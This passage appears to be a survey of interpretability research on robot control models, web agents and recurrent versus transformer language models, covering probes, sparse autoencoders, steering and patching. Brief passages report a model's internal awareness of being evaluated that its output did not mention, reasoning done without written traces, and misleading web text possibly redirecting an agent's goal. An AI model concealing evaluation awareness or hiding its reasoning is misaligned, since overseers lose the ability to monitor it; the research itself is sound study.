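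OpenVLA, which has 7 billion parameters, outputs each action as seven tokens, and each token selects one of 256 bins for one part of the movement. Every bin has its own score, so a researcher can measure how much each component of the network contributes to the difference between two bins' scores, as in a gridworld agent. The result is harder to interpret than in a gridworld because neighbouring bins represent nearly the same movement, so a large difference between their scores may have no practical effect.

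In the other design, a language-model backbone processes the images and the instruction, and a smaller transformer called the action expert produces the movement as continuous numbers. The model π0.5 works this way. Its expert starts from random noise a and refines it over K steps, computing a correction v each time:

a ← a + v/K.

Attribution can divide up each correction, but a component's effect on the final movement also depends on how later steps respond. For example, with K = 2 and invented numbers for one coordinate, noise of 0.8 and corrections of −0.6 and −0.2 give a movement of 0.8 − 0.6/2 − 0.2/2 = 0.4. If one head supplied −0.2 of the first correction, its direct share of the movement is −0.1. Without that head, the first correction would be −0.4, and the second step would start from 0.6 instead of 0.5. The network might then compute a second correction of −0.4, and the movement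 would still be 0.4.

The backbone is a bigger problem for direct attribution. It affects the expert only through attention, and the model discards the backbone's final output, so no backbone component adds anything directly to the movement. Direct attribution therefore gives every backbone component a score of zero, even though they process the scene and the instruction.

One advantage of continuous outputs over logits is that each number, such as a movement of 2 cm, can be interpreted without comparing it to the alternatives.

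Image patches make activation patching harder too. In MemoryDT, two runs could differ at a single token, but moving a mug by 5 cm changes several image patches, and one patch may contain part of the mug and part of the gripper. Once the robot moves differently in the two runs, its camera images also differ.

### Reading neurons as words

The first attempt to steer these models relied on their origin as language models. An MLP's output is a sum of fixed vectors, one per neuron, each multiplied by that neuron's activity. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025) passed each vector through the output layer to see which tokens it favoured. One neuron in a robot model favoured "tough", "strength" and "strongest". They estimated that fine-tuning had repurposed less than a quarter of the neurons to predict actions.

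They then grouped neurons with related words and fixed their activity at a high value. In simulation, OpenVLA moved its arm 27.7% further per step on average when the "fast" neurons were fixed high than when the "slow" ones were. On a real UR5 arm, they steered π0-FAST, which also outputs actions as tokens, after fine-tuning it on recordings of movements that varied in height or speed. The instructions used in fine-tuning didn't mention either.

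Steering the "low" neurons lowered the arm's path, and steering the "slow" neurons shortened its predicted movements. The "high" and "fast" neurons had little effect, possibly because the robot already moved high and fast by default. In the speed test, the robot always executed the unsteered action while the researchers recorded what the steered model would have done. The test therefore does not show how the robot behaves when it moves slowly for a whole task. Each condition had ten runs.

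This method shows what a neuron writes but not what activates it, so it explains only part of the weights. It also depends on a vocabulary, which an action expert doesn't have.

Linear probes need no vocabulary. Buurmeijer and colleagues trained them on four models and could usually read the robot's state more accurately than its coming action. They then used the probes for control. If a probe with weights w gives a reading p and the user wants at most L, the smallest change to the activations that brings the reading down to L is

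(L − p) w / |w|².

The method kept π0.5's behaviour within the chosen limits more often, both in simulation and on a real robot arm, without harming task performance. It averages the activations over all tokens and adds the same change to each one, so it doesn't use the token sequence.

### Features that memorise demonstrations

In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models*, Swann, McGranahan and colleagues (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on π0.5 and OpenVLA and judged 95 of 120 sampled features interpretable. Many of these only marked a single scene or demonstration.

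To estimate how many, they labelled 30 features by hand for each dataset and fitted a classifier to statistics such as how many episodes a feature is active in and for how long. It classed about 97% of the backbone features as memorised when π0.5 had been fine-tuned on LIBERO, a simulated benchmark with 130 tasks, and 89% for DROID, a set of real-robot recordings with 1,545 tasks. This agrees with Hilton's diversity hypothesis, that varied training data produce interpretable features. But each dataset had its own classifier, which may account for some of the difference.

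A few features were general, and two of them had clear effects when the researchers strengthened them in simulation, testing each on three tasks. One was active when the gripper was above an object, and strengthening it made the robot hover there without grasping. The other was active while the robot carried an object. Strengthening it made the robot skip the grasp and go straight to the destination, once pushing the basket out of the way.

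In *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026) blame the high share of memorised features on the method, particularly averaging all of a frame's tokens before training the autoencoder. They trained theirs on each token separately. They named features from a list of concepts fixed in advance, such as "gripper closing next", and kept a name only if it was at least 90% precise on new episodes. Many names passed, and on OpenVLA some also held on a task the autoencoder had never seen. This shows that general features exist, but a large dictionary can contain many of them and still consist mostly of memorised ones.

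Their steering results show that a feature named for the movement it predicts can push the robot the opposite way when strengthened. In OpenVLA, fixing one feature at a high value moved the arm in the named direction for 12 of 14 motion concepts. In π0.5, however, the arm moved along the right axis but in the wrong direction. Strengthening the feature for movement along +x reduced the share of steps in that direction from 36% to 6%.

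### Removing features one at a time

Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, looked for features connected to events in the robot's movement. They found the points where the gripper's path changed, grouped similar points within each task, and ranked features by how sharply their activity changed there. They then removed the top features one at a time and compared the results with removing random ones:

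| Where the feature was | Success before | Event feature removed | Random feature removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, last layer | 68.0% | 48.8% | 68.7% |
| π0.5 backbone, layer 11 | 96.8% | 94.2% | 95.8% |
| π0.5 action expert, layer 11 | 96.4% | 0.0% | 88.3% |

Only the OpenVLA result supports the idea that selecting features by events finds especially important ones. In the action expert, intervening on features chosen only for being highly active did as much damage as using those chosen by events. In the backbone, hardly any single feature mattered.

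The autoencoders could also make the robot fail even when no features were edited. At OpenVLA's layer 16, the reconstruction captured 99.9% of the variation in the activations, but the robot never succeeded when the reconstruction replaced them. Jin and colleagues explain that small errors shift the chosen action bins and accumulate from step to step until the robot stalls. π0.5 kept working with reconstructed activations at every layer they tested.

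Gentler edits changed how the robot did a task. Amplifying one action-expert feature made the robot lift a bowl 7.2 cm higher, and amplifying another made it lift a bowl 6.1 cm higher, with every trial successful at that strength. The second feature came from the random sample, so the ranking wasn't necessary to find it. When a real robot was told to approach red or yellow poker-style chips, suppressing features in the last expert layer moved its arm away from the correct pile, but the researchers could not reliably choose which pile it approached.

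### Replaying one task in another scene

In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) extended activation patching to whole episodes. They recorded a robot model's activations during one task and inserted them at every step while the robot faced another scene. With π0.5, the arm followed the recorded task's movements 99.6% of the time. In 50 trials on a real arm, they moved the recorded object by 10 to 15 cm, and the arm went to the old position every time. They conclude that these models store movements tied to fixed positions in the workspace.

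The experiment is weaker evidence for this than it appears from the numbers. In π0.5, it overwrote the last two of the expert's 18 layers at all 50 action positions, leaving almost no computation that could respond to the new scene. Even a model that located objects correctly would then repeat the recorded movement. The same caution applied to edits of the Sokoban network's next-action channels.

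Probes in the study could identify the type of instruction from the activations with over 99% accuracy, even though several models often ignored the instruction. When told not to do a task, π0.5 did it anyway in 29 of 30 trials. Editing the backbone at the instruction's token positions restored the choice of goal in four of five models when no instruction was given. The token sequence does help here, because the words of an instruction have known positions even when the objects in the image do not.

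### Warnings of failure

Features can help with monitoring without explaining much. In *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?*, Rogers, Lin and Brown (2026) recorded 500 OpenVLA episodes, about half of them successful, and predicted the outcome from sparse features of the first layer. They also restarted the simulator from saved moments to estimate when each failure became unavoidable.

Before that point, a predictor using the features ranked a failing episode above a successful one 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Using the unprocessed activations gave 65%, and the margins of error overlap. An alarm with a strict threshold caught 33% of failures in time and went off in 14% of successful episodes. With a lenient threshold, it caught 88% of failures but went off in 64% of successful episodes. The success rate was 12% on one task and 80% on another, so the predictor could beat guessing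 partly by recognising the task.

Rogers and colleagues had a vision-language model describe what the robot was doing when certain features became more active. Most descriptions helped predict the features' activity in new clips, but the one for a gripper approaching a moka pot did worse than chance. The researchers did not edit any features, so the features may reflect a failure in progress without contributing to it.

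Ahmed and colleagues built a similar alarm from their named features. It separated failures from successes almost perfectly on π0.5 in simulation, about as well as an alarm that used all the activations, and gave half as many false alarms. Explaining the failures was harder. A language model given the record of named features identified the right type of failure in 15 of 48 OpenVLA cases, and in 3 of 8 cases on a real robot placing a pot and lid on a stove. The language model often confused failing to grasp the lid with failing to put it down, because the features for holding the lid were briefly active even when the robot's hand was empty.

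## Language-model agents

Bloom chose decision transformers mostly because studying them might help explain language models. By 2026, language models were acting as agents, browsing websites, calling software tools and working through multi-step tasks. Tools that work on a small decision transformer might also work on these agents, or discoveries about it might also be true of them. The tools could carry over even if the discoveries don't, so each claim needs its own evidence. In *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of a GridWorld Agent-Simulator (Part 1 of N)*, Bloom conceded that toy models might not help with language models but thought the idea worth testing.

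### Bloom's comparison, three years later

Bloom listed five similarities between decision transformers and the systems researchers want to align, followed by three differences, which Bloom called "features not bugs". Most of the similarities still hold, with qualifications:

| Bloom's point in 2023 | Language-model agents in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Both learn to predict the next token | True at first, but reinforcement learning often follows |
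| Both are transformers | Still true |
| Both handle several kinds of input | True of many, though some web agents read only text |
| Developers can pre-train and then fine-tune both | True, but MemoryDT had no fine-tuning stage |
| Steering is an important part of using both | True, but users give instructions, not a return-to-go |
| Decision transformers usually output only actions | A larger difference now that agents also write out their reasoning |
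| Decision transformers are much smaller | MemoryDT is thousands of times smaller than even a small web agent |
| Decision transformers have seen little practical use | Language-model agents now act on real systems |

Steering MemoryDT with a return-to-go bears a fairly loose resemblance to prompting a language model. A commenter asked Bloom why the return-to-go isn't just another input token. Bloom replied that it is, but that it predicts the agent's behaviour unusually well because it was calculated from the rest of the recorded episode. An instruction to find a used car conveys what the user wants, but not how the episode will end. Bloom was willing to drop the return-to-go from a planned agent that would follow written instructions. That agent would have been a closer stand-in for a language model than MemoryDT.

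Bloom studied agents mainly because they have to be consistent. An agent can fetch a key and unlock a door only if many separate runs of the network lead to compatible choices, and this consistency is easier to study in a gridworld than in a chatbot trying to start a business. MemoryDT hardly tests it, since Bloom found only one real decision on its usual route, the turn at the junction.

A language-model agent also writes text before it acts, and its later choices depend on that text. Researchers can read the text, which gives them evidence that no decision transformer provides, but it may be becoming a less complete record of the agent's reasoning. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

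### What reinforcement learning changes

If online reinforcement learning greatly changes a language model's internal mechanisms, a network trained only to imitate recorded behavior is a poor proxy for the resulting model. Bloom wanted to fine-tune a gridworld agent and see which circuits changed, but left this for future work.

Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, measured the changes in language models that they trained to solve maths problems. Their main model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, has 1.5 billion parameters and 28 layers. They saved 13 versions of it, from before training to step 600. A separate sparse autoencoder for each version would have numbered its features arbitrarily, so nobody could have followed a feature from one version to the next. They therefore trained one autoencoder per layer on activations pooled from all 13 versions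 and then kept it fixed. Each feature is the same direction throughout, and its drift is simply

Δ = average activation after training − average activation before training.

Only about ten of the 12,288 features changed substantially. The largest drift was 0.013 in layers 6 and 13, but 0.060 in layer 27, close to the output. Du's group also found that, of the features active before or after training, 71.6% were active both times. The paper describes this as a turnover of about 28%, but if the same number of features were active each time, only about one in six of the original features dropped out.

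The features that grew stronger mostly mark arithmetic operators, paragraph breaks and the edges of formulas. Those that weakened concern the content of the problem, such as its units. This makes sense given the reward, which the model earned only if its answer was correct and also inside a particular marker. Du and colleagues then added the strengthened features to the original model's activations, without training it:

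| Version | Correct and marked | Correct, ignoring the marker | Marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5.0% | 27.5% | 9.2% |
| Original with features added | 19.2% | 33.3% | 60.0% |
| After reinforcement learning | 17.5% | 30.8% | 53.3% |

The margins of error are wide, but the edited model closely matches the trained one. Most of the early gain came from marking answers that the model could already find. In a related test, Du's group took 29 problems that a maths-focused model solved only after training. The untrained version solved all 29 when it had 64 attempts at each.

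Longer training did improve the reasoning. After 2,000 more steps, the share of correct answers, ignoring the marker, rose from 30.0% to 40.8%. Du and colleagues found a set of features that the trained model needs for arithmetic. Removing them lowered its accuracy on one set of school problems from 35.8% to 24.2%. Forcing them to be active in the original model, however, recovered only about 6 of the 34 percentage points that training had added. These features stay active while the trained model writes but fade in the original, and a static edit evidently can't reproduce whatever sustains them.

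The conclusion that little changes inside the model is less secure than the steering result. The autoencoder leaves more than half of the variation in the activations unexplained, so it could miss some changes. The drift measurements come from the last token of the problem, before the model starts its answer. The same formatting features grew stronger in models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, but the ablations on those models were inconclusive. None of these models was acting in an environment, and rewarding an agent for using tools over many steps may change more inside the model than rewarding a single maths answer does.

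Most of an imitator's features survive, at least in short training of this kind, so it is a better stand-in than one might expect. The features that sustain arithmetic are a reason not to assume the same of longer training.

### A web agent that invents buttons

Aghzal, Geva and colleagues argue in *Toward Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Agents* (2026) that explaining an agent's whole trajectory, its sequence of observations and actions, requires new methods. They distinguish surface-level failures, where the model writes something wrong in one place, such as a malformed command, from trajectory-level failures, where each action may look sensible but the agent has committed to a bad plan, perhaps several steps earlier.

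They argue that current tools depend on three assumptions that fail in long runs: a few components or input tokens are responsible for the output, researchers can build a nearly identical run for comparison, and everything that matters happens inside the network. MemoryDT easily met the second assumption because Bloom could replace a key with a ball without changing anything else.

Their case study uses Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a language model with 28 layers, to carry out tasks on live websites. At each step the model receives a list of the possible actions on the page. Of its 2,071 actions over 300 episodes, 32.6% referred to something that wasn't on the list. For instance, when asked to find a 2022 Tesla Model 3 on a car dealer's site, it tried to type into a search box that didn't exist.

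The logit lens showed that in layers 21 to 27, the model settled on words that matched the page when it went on to produce a valid action, but on generic words like "Search" or "Explore" when it went on to invent one. Aghzal and colleagues think the model commits to a general intention before taking into account what the page offers.

They had less success finding the responsible components. They multiplied the output of each MLP by ten, one at a time, and added noise to each attention head, but no component stood out. They then changed groups of components together. The best combination corrected 8.9% of the invented actions and spoiled 2.4% of the valid ones. At those rates, it would correct about 60 actions in the whole dataset and spoil more than 30.

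This suggests the computation is spread out, but the interventions were crude. Multiplying layer 15's output by ten produced a broken string of digits, unlike the plausible made-up labels the model normally produces. A test that makes the model fail in a different way from its natural error can easily miss the cause of that error.

Activation patching showed that the list of actions is an important part of the input. Restoring its activations at layer 27 recovered up to 0.36 of the probability of "Search". But patching did not show which of the list's many properties matters. Aghzal's group contrast this with a question about the Eiffel Tower, where replacing the landmark's name with "Colosseum" changes the answer from Paris to Rome.

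To build matched runs, they took cases where the model had acted correctly and deleted the chosen action from the list. The model invented an action in only 38% of these cases and otherwise picked another valid one. The two runs then reached different pages, so their later steps were not comparable. The 38% still provide usable pairs for studying a single decision, and most of the experiments on MemoryDT also studied only single decisions.

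Linear probes worked better. At the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything, a probe at layer 18 ranked an invented action above a valid one 80% of the time. This shows that the model is already likely to go wrong when it starts writing. Aghzal and colleagues take it as evidence that the failure starts earlier than the step where it appears, but the end of the prompt belongs to the same step as the action, so the result doesn't show that the model went wrong on an earlier page.

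Adding a probe's direction to the layer 17 activations prevented up to 85% of the invented actions but turned 7% of the valid ones into inventions. This is good evidence of control, the second level of explanation, although an action on the list can still be wrong for the task. Both the probe and the steering became much less effective when the researchers presented the list as numbered lines instead of JSON, a structured data format, so the direction must depend partly on how the list looks.

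In an existing sparse autoencoder with 131,072 features, the features that differed most between valid and invented actions had no clear connection to websites or plans. That autoencoder was trained on ordinary text, so the result doesn't rule out useful features in one trained on agents' activity. Researchers have trained autoencoders this way on robot models.

The case study only partly supports the broader argument. Each invented action is visible in a single output, and none of the experiments follows a mistake from one page to a later one. The experiments show how hard it is to explain one step of a realistic agent. Long runs are probably even harder to explain, especially on live websites, which researchers can't reset to an earlier state as they can a gridworld.

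### Which tools carry over

The logit lens, probes and patching all run on a web agent, as expected, since most of them came from language-model research. Small agents would be more useful for testing newer tools, but some of these tools depend on the network being able to use words.

Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe the J++ lens, a relative of the logit lens. It applies one fixed matrix to a layer's activations and interprets the result as output tokens. The matrix is computed by averaging derivatives over many token positions, after discarding groups of activations that give poor readings. In their preliminary tests, it found the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than earlier versions. On MemoryDT, a lens like this could describe activations only in terms of seven actions, whatever the network was representing.

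Natural language autoencoders depend on words even more. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) trains two copies of the language model being studied, one to describe an activation in a short text and the other to reconstruct the activation from that text. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases where the model's activations represented that it was being evaluated but its output did not mention this. Training rewards accurate reconstruction rather than truthful descriptions, so the researchers checked these cases with other methods. MemoryDT does not produce text, so a copy of it could not describe its activations.

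An interpretability tool that gives a plausible answer on a larger model may still not work there. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) describe a brain scan in which a dead salmon seemed to respond to photographs of people, because the analysis had not corrected for the number of comparisons. They point out that probes, sparse autoencoders and even causal analyses can produce plausible explanations of neural networks with random weights. Jenner's group guarded against this in their chess work by testing their probe on a random network. For the same reason, the steering experiment on the web agent is more convincing than the probe's accuracy.

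### Whether discoveries carry over

There is much less evidence that findings about small agents hold for language-model agents. In Bloom's obstacle-avoiding agent, removing a single attention head caused collisions. Aghzal and colleagues found no single component with a comparable role in the web agent.

Like MemoryDT, the web agent has a direction that partly controls its behaviour, and its computation seems to be spread over many components. But researchers had already found controlling directions in language models, and they noticed these resemblances afterwards rather than predicting them.

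A better test would start from a specific finding, such as that two false balls can outweigh a real key in MemoryDT because the network adds up evidence along one direction. If language-model agents represent their instructions in a similar way, several misleading phrases on a web page should together shift the agent's activations along the corresponding direction and change its goal. Nobody seems to have tested such a prediction, so the idea that findings from MemoryDT carry over to language-model agents remains mostly speculative.

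### How much of a large model anyone can explain

Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to explain networks completely, by breaking them into understandable parts and describing how the parts interact. Lindsey reports that the team's priorities have shifted substantially over the past year, toward research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months and toward new ways to describe a model's thinking at different levels of abstraction. Google DeepMind's team made a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering a year earlier (Smith, Nanda and colleagues, 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*).

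These decisions don't show that a complete explanation is impossible. One of Lindsey's reasons is that researchers can't wait for a complete theory before investigating models that have attacked real computer systems.

Researchers at Goodfire, an interpretability company, are optimistic about the original aim. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), argues that people can now understand most neurons even in models with trillions of parameters, but calls this a working hypothesis. Many researchers had given up on single neurons because some seemed to respond to unrelated things, such as a neuron in an image model that responded to both cats and cars. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, Cammarata now thinks this neuron detects a V shape common to both.

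Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a language model with 35 billion parameters. Removing the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations they studied increased the model's prediction error by only 2.9%, so its predictions depend mostly on a few strong activations at a time. They then had AI agents write a short description of each neuron they examined. Given a description, another model could tell text that activates the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy, though this test is fairly easy because random text rarely resembles what a neuron detects. In a harder test, they replaced a neuron's strong activations with values predicted from its description, which repaired 73% of the repairable damage from removing the neuron.

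These results are more encouraging than the earlier work on MLP neurons, but critics question how much they show. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University described Cammarata's essay as little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton, who had worked with Cammarata on the CoinRun agent, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models. Part of Hilton and Cammarata's disagreement may be about what counts as understanding. Someone could accurately describe every neuron in the web agent and still not know why it looks for a search box that isn't there.

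## Studies that change the architecture and keep the task or data

The agents examined so far differ in much more than architecture, but a few studies change the architecture and keep most other things fixed. Most of these studies are about language models, not agents. They measure whether an interpretability tool works or whether two networks resemble each other, not how deeply anyone explained the networks.

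### Transformer tools on recurrent language models

Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024), in *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, tried tools developed for transformers on Mamba and RWKV. These recurrent language models carry a fixed-size state from token to token instead of using attention to access earlier tokens. The best-matched pair was a 2.8-billion-parameter Mamba model and BTLM, a 3-billion-parameter transformer, both trained on the same text dataset.

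One tool Paulo and colleagues used was a steering vector, computed from answers that do and don't show a given behaviour. Across seven behaviours, steering changed the probability of a behaviour by at most 0.15 in Mamba and 0.20 in BTLM. They had expected recurrent models to be easier to steer, because all information from earlier tokens passes through one compressed state. Editing that state could make RWKV write a story in French, but editing the state and the residual stream together had only slightly more effect than either edit alone.

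The tuned lens is a logit lens with a small learned correction for each layer. Its predictions improved steadily with depth in the recurrent models, as in transformers. Probing also worked on a recurrent model. Paulo's group fine-tuned Mamba to answer wrongly whenever the name "Bob" was in the prompt. Probes trained only on prompts without "Bob" still recovered the right answers fairly well.

The lens works on Mamba and RWKV because their layers, like a transformer's, add their outputs to a residual stream. A recurrent agent built from such layers would therefore have the running sum that Turner found lacking in the maze agent, without needing attention. This weakens the case for decision transformers in particular, but not the complaint about the Impala design.

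### The same features, one token later

In *Towards Universality*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024) compared what is learned by Pythia, a transformer with 160 million parameters, and a Mamba model with 130 million, both trained on the same text with the same tokens. They trained sparse autoencoders on each model. For each Pythia feature, they then found the Mamba feature whose activity correlated with it most closely over a million tokens.

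The average correlation between features in the two architectures was 0.74. In two controls, a second Pythia trained from a different random seed scored 0.76, and a second set of autoencoders on the original Pythia scored 0.81. Changing the architecture therefore lowered the correlation only slightly more than changing the seed did. The closest matches were mostly simple features that respond to a single token, so the result is less informative about complex features.

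Nagaraj, Oruganti and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers*, report that 99.98% of Mamba's features align with a feature in a smaller Pythia model. This is much weaker evidence than it sounds, because even for the best pair, only 41% of the tokens that activated either feature activated both. They also set the threshold for "aligned" after seeing the scores, and had no baseline for chance matches.

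Similar features can still take part in different circuits. Wang's group studied induction, in which a model that has seen "A B" earlier in a text predicts B when A appears again. In a transformer, one attention head copies A's identity onto the token for B, and a later head uses it to find B. Each Mamba layer has a short convolution that mixes a token with the few before it. Using path patching, the group found that this convolution combines A and B at the token after B, and one layer then stores the pair in its state. They don't know why the two are combined at that token instead of at B.

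Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025) ran a more controlled test in *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models*. They trained seven small architectures from scratch on the same recall task, in which a model reads pairs such as "A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1" and must then answer "C" with "3". They corrupted the first C and restored the original activations between the first two layers, one token at a time.

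Restoring the token "3" raised the probability of the right answer from 5% to 100% in the transformer but had no effect in Mamba. Restoring the final "C" brought Mamba back to its normal 90%, so Mamba seemed to retrieve the answer in a single step. To patch inside the layer, Arora and colleagues had to load the weights into a different implementation of Mamba. They found that in nine of the ten Mamba models that had learned the task reasonably well, the short convolution had moved the key's identity to the next key, here "F". Mamba was therefore carrying out two steps within one layer, with the same delay that Wang's group had found.

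This modestly favours the transformer. Patching worked on both architectures, but in the transformer the two steps fell in separate layers, where a researcher would normally look. The difference also depends on the task. Mamba models trained without the short convolution failed on the first task, but on a second task, where a key and its value needn't be adjacent, they learned a two-layer mechanism like the transformer's.

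### How many heads do the work

Bick, Xing and Gu (2025), in *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models*, studied much larger models answering multiple-choice questions. In both transformers and recurrent models, they found that one component gathers each answer option into the option's last token, and a later one selects among those summaries. They call the later components aggregate heads, and use "head" for the corresponding parts of recurrent layers too. They pruned three models and counted how many aggregate heads each needed:

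| Model | Type | Aggregate heads kept | Share of original score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | transformer | 1 | 98% |
| Llamba-8B | recurrent, distilled from Llama | 2 | 95% |
| Falcon-Mamba-7B | recurrent | 4 | 86% |

Llamba is the most useful case here because it is a recurrent network trained to copy a transformer, the reverse of MemoryDT. Its gathering and selecting heads are in the same layers as Llama's, but none is as strong as Llama's best. The training method encourages the heads to form in the same layers because it matches Llamba to Llama layer by layer.

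In another experiment, Bick and colleagues distilled each of Llama's layers separately and assembled the results into a copy. The copy scored 33% on the questions, against Llama's 67%. Putting back Llama's layer 17 raised the score to 50%, and putting back only one attention head from that layer raised it to 44%. Putting back most other layers made no difference or lowered the score.

Bick's group say their results differ from Arora's because Arora used shallow models and artificial tasks. The results disagree less than they first appear to, since Arora's patches inside the layer also revealed two steps. If attention concentrates a function in fewer components, ablation should find it more easily in a transformer, and Bick's counts are the best evidence of this.

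However, using attention doesn't guarantee that a few heads will carry out most of a task. *Architecture, Not Scale* (2026) compares transformers with two kinds of attention on three well-studied language tasks. In grouped-query attention, where several heads share keys and values, one or two heads carried out most of the computation. In ordinary multi-head attention, the computation was spread over tens to hundreds of heads, and the most important heads differed between easy and hard inputs. The original decision transformer uses GPT-2's design, which has ordinary multi-head attention.

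Recurrent models also remain less explored. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (November 2026) lists basic questions about them as open, including how they store information in their states and how to trace cause and effect across state updates.

### A decision transformer without the transformer

Siebenborn and colleagues made the corresponding change to an agent. They kept the decision transformer's series of returns-to-go, observations and actions, and its training on recordings, but replaced the transformer with an LSTM. They also trained a plain feed-forward network to imitate the recorded actions from the current observation alone. The tasks were to balance a pendulum upright or swing it up from below. The Furuta pendulum hangs from a rotating arm. With expert recordings, the average returns in simulation were:

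| Task | Recordings | Decision transformer | LSTM version | Feed-forward imitator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuJoCo pendulum, balancing | 1,000 | 455 | 985 | 62 |
| OpenAI pendulum, swing-up | −208 | −761 | −253 | −236 |
| Furuta pendulum, balancing | 5.95 | 0.46 | 5.93 | 1.82 |
| Furuta pendulum, swing-up | 2.93 | 0.74 | 1.79 | 0.87 |

The LSTM version beat the decision transformer on every task. This doesn't show that LSTMs are better in general, because the code used the original decision transformer's default settings. The tasks also need little memory, unlike one where the agent has to recall a key. On a real Furuta pendulum, the feed-forward imitator balanced about as well as the LSTM version, while the decision transformer failed.

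Changing the requested return had no effect on either sequence model, whereas Bloom's agents at least distinguished success from failure. This may be because nearly every expert episode in the two balancing tasks had the same return, which gave the network almost nothing to learn from the label. Return-to-go provides a ready-made way to control a model only if the returns in its training recordings vary enough.

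Siebenborn's group measured performance and did not examine the networks' internals. Their LSTM version would still be a useful control for the interpretability claim, because it has no attention maps but learns by imitation from the same tokens as a decision transformer. If researchers found it as easy to interpret as the transformer, imitation or the choice of tokens would explain that ease better than attention would. Later designs offer further controls. Decision ConvFormer uses convolutions in place of attention, and Decision Mamba uses Mamba layers, which would keep the residual stream.

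### Different networks playing Sokoban

The closest comparison among actor-critics is in Sokoban. Bush and colleagues trained the recurrent DRC, whose plan researchers could read and edit, and a ResNet, using the same algorithm and number of steps for both. The ResNet has 24 blocks of convolutional layers and no memory, so it has to plan from scratch at every move.

Their probes found a plan there too, again stored square by square, but it developed from block to block instead of from tick to tick. Predictions of box pushes improved until about the tenth block and predictions of the agent's own moves until about the sixteenth, after which both got worse. Edits using the probes' directions could redirect the agent, though Bush's group had to make them four times as strong as in the main DRC experiments. The edits worked very well in the first block, even though the probes were more accurate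 later. A researcher who edited only the block with the most accurate probe could have underestimated how much control was possible.

Taufeeque and colleagues trained a different ResNet, with nine blocks, alongside their recurrent network. A probe that read all its layers predicted box directions with an F1 score of 84.5%, about the same as for the recurrent network. A probe that read only the best single layer scored 63.9%, so the plan is spread across layers. The ResNet had more than twice as many parameters but solved 59% of medium-difficulty levels, while the recurrent network solved 77%.

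Depth may matter more here than the lack of recurrence. Bush's group also trained a recurrent network with nine layers that run only once per move. Its plan was clear only in layers 6 to 9, whereas the standard DRC's plan is readable in all three layers. Edits again had to be four times as strong.

Reusing layers should also reduce the work of reading weights. The kernels that Taufeeque and colleagues traced in the recurrent player belong to three layers that repeat, whereas Bush's ResNet has 48 convolutions in its blocks, each used once per move. This comparison somewhat understates the recurrent network's complexity, since each of its layers has several gates, but nobody seems to have traced the ResNet's kernels in similar detail.

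Both groups kept Sokoban and the online actor-critic training fixed while changing the network. The results show that a readable plan doesn't depend on recurrence. They provide no direct evidence about attention, because neither group trained a transformer on Sokoban. Training one online, with a token for each square, would allow that comparison.

Bush's group also kept the architecture and changed the task, training a DRC on Mini PacMan, where ghosts chase the agent through a maze. They found little sign of the movement plan that had been clear in Sokoban. Probes did better when they had to predict only the next 16 steps, and predicting the direction of movement also required activations from neighbouring squares. The Sokoban agent must therefore have been easy to interpret partly because of the task.

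### The comparison Bloom proposed

In 2023, Bloom suggested comparing a decision transformer with the actor-critic that generated its training data. No published study appears to have examined the internals of both networks with the same methods.

Even that comparison would change both the architecture and the training. To separate their effects, researchers would need four networks on the Memory task: a recurrent network and a transformer trained online with PPO, and another of each trained on the same recordings. All four would need the same coded view of the grid and similar success rates. Researchers could then swap the first key for a ball in each network and compare how much of the resulting change in the turn they can trace to particular weights, and how many hours the tracing takes.
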